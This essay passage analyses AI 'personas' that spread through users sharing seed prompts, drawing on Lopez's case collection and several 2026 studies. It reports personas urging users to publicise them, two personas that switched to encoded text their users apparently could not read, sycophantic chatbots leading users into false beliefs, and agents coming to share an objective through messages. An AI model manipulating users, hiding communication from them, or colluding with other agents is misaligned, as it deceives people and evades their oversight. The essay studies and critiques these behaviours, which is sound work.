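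Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found and recorded the cases without using AI. There were almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez also tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half of them produced a persona like those in the collected cases. This is careful observation of something few people had noticed, but the sample isn't representative because it leaves out people who talked to a persona and never posted about it.

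Searching public posts selects for personas that get people to post. Suppose a million users each meet a slightly different persona, and one in ten thousand of these personas happens to ask its user to tell the world. If every user who is asked agrees, a hundred posts appear, all about personas that asked for publicity. A reader of those posts might well conclude that such personas generally want to spread.

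Selection can also continue after the first posts. If users copy the seeds that work and ignore the rest, later seeds will work better, even if no one knows why. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread themselves among language model agents. The examples that the researchers evolved had recurring themes that had little to do with each message's subject, including resonance, a coming unity and the model as a carrier of memory. Perhaps such talk helps a message spread, or perhaps models just write this way when playing a mysterious AI. In either case, a text can describe its reader as a carrier without having looked for one.

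Lopez considers whether the personas spread through selection or spread themselves deliberately, and thinks the most likely explanation is mostly selection. The best evidence for deliberation is a conversation in which two personas exchanged instructions for encoding text and then continued entirely in code, presumably without their users knowing what they were saying. The personas seem to have prepared for an obstacle in advance, which never happened in the spread of spires. A language model can also plan, so we can't rule out search as easily as we could with a tune or a chain letter. But if there was search, it was done by the models playing the personas. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of science fiction, and Lopez found the personas' plans for replacing civilisation "very silly".

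The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a conscious being is in trouble will naturally post its messages, and that this may be misguided altruism rather than infection. An account of Christianity that described how believers copy the Bible but not what they believe would miss the main reason they copy it. Another commenter replied that it can be useful to study how a belief spreads without going into its details. nostalgebraist answered that we can't predict which texts will spread unless we know why people choose to spread them. Lopez agreed that many users act from altruism and curiosity, but said that a host's willingness to help doesn't make something less of a parasite.

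Lopez's reply is right about parasites, since an ant's feelings make no difference to what a fungus does to it. But nostalgebraist explains the posting better. A user can hear that her chatbot wants to be free, believe it, and decide to write on Reddit. The persona's text affects her through its meaning, much as the "Free Lunch" sign does. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers an explanation of the beliefs. It models conversations with a chatbot biased towards agreeing with its user, and argues that they can lead even a perfectly rational user to become confident of something false. Such a chatbot doesn't need to want anything in order to spread, although its bias towards agreement doesn't by itself explain why people share seeds.

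It is also unclear how much information a seed transmits. One commenter compared the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in a way they were already capable of. On this view, GPT-4o already had a tendency to play such characters, and the seed only triggered it. Another commenter, who described recovering from a months-long altered state, reported that a single short text had produced the same persona in models from several companies. If that is accurate, the text must carry a fair amount of information. Researchers could test this by giving the same seeds to many models and asking people who don't know which seed was used to sort the resulting personas. If people sorted them by model, the seeds would be only triggers.

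Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it runs on. Even if this is right, a persona that wants to be copied has a goal, as the mason does, and is not itself a goal. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, comes closer to the view that goals recruit carriers. It argues that the replicator is a pattern of information beneath the persona, and that the persona is only a symptom. A sincerely friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. But the paper compares this pattern to a virus, with "no independent capacity to move or act".

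The reply also predicts that patterns that spread through long private relationships should become less harmful to their users than patterns that spread through public posts, because a user who breaks down can't keep up a relationship but may already have posted a manifesto. Distinct strains should therefore develop, and if the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. A commenter doubted that selection among personas was needed at all. Training could have taught GPT-4o to produce vaguely spiritual text because some users enjoyed it, and new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once the model was gone. That timing suggests the model was largely responsible, though Lopez had found personas that moved to other companies' models and some new cases after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025.

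OpenAI restored the model within days because users campaigned for it. The users knew what they had lost and whom to complain to, and they would have had the same reasons to complain if no persona had ever asked them to. Their campaign therefore does not show that the personas were defending themselves through them.

An aim can also spread between AI systems without a human carrier. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that many OpenAI agents with separate tasks came to share an objective by sending one another messages. In such cases the carriers do the recruiting, since the agents that already have the aim write the messages that the others read.
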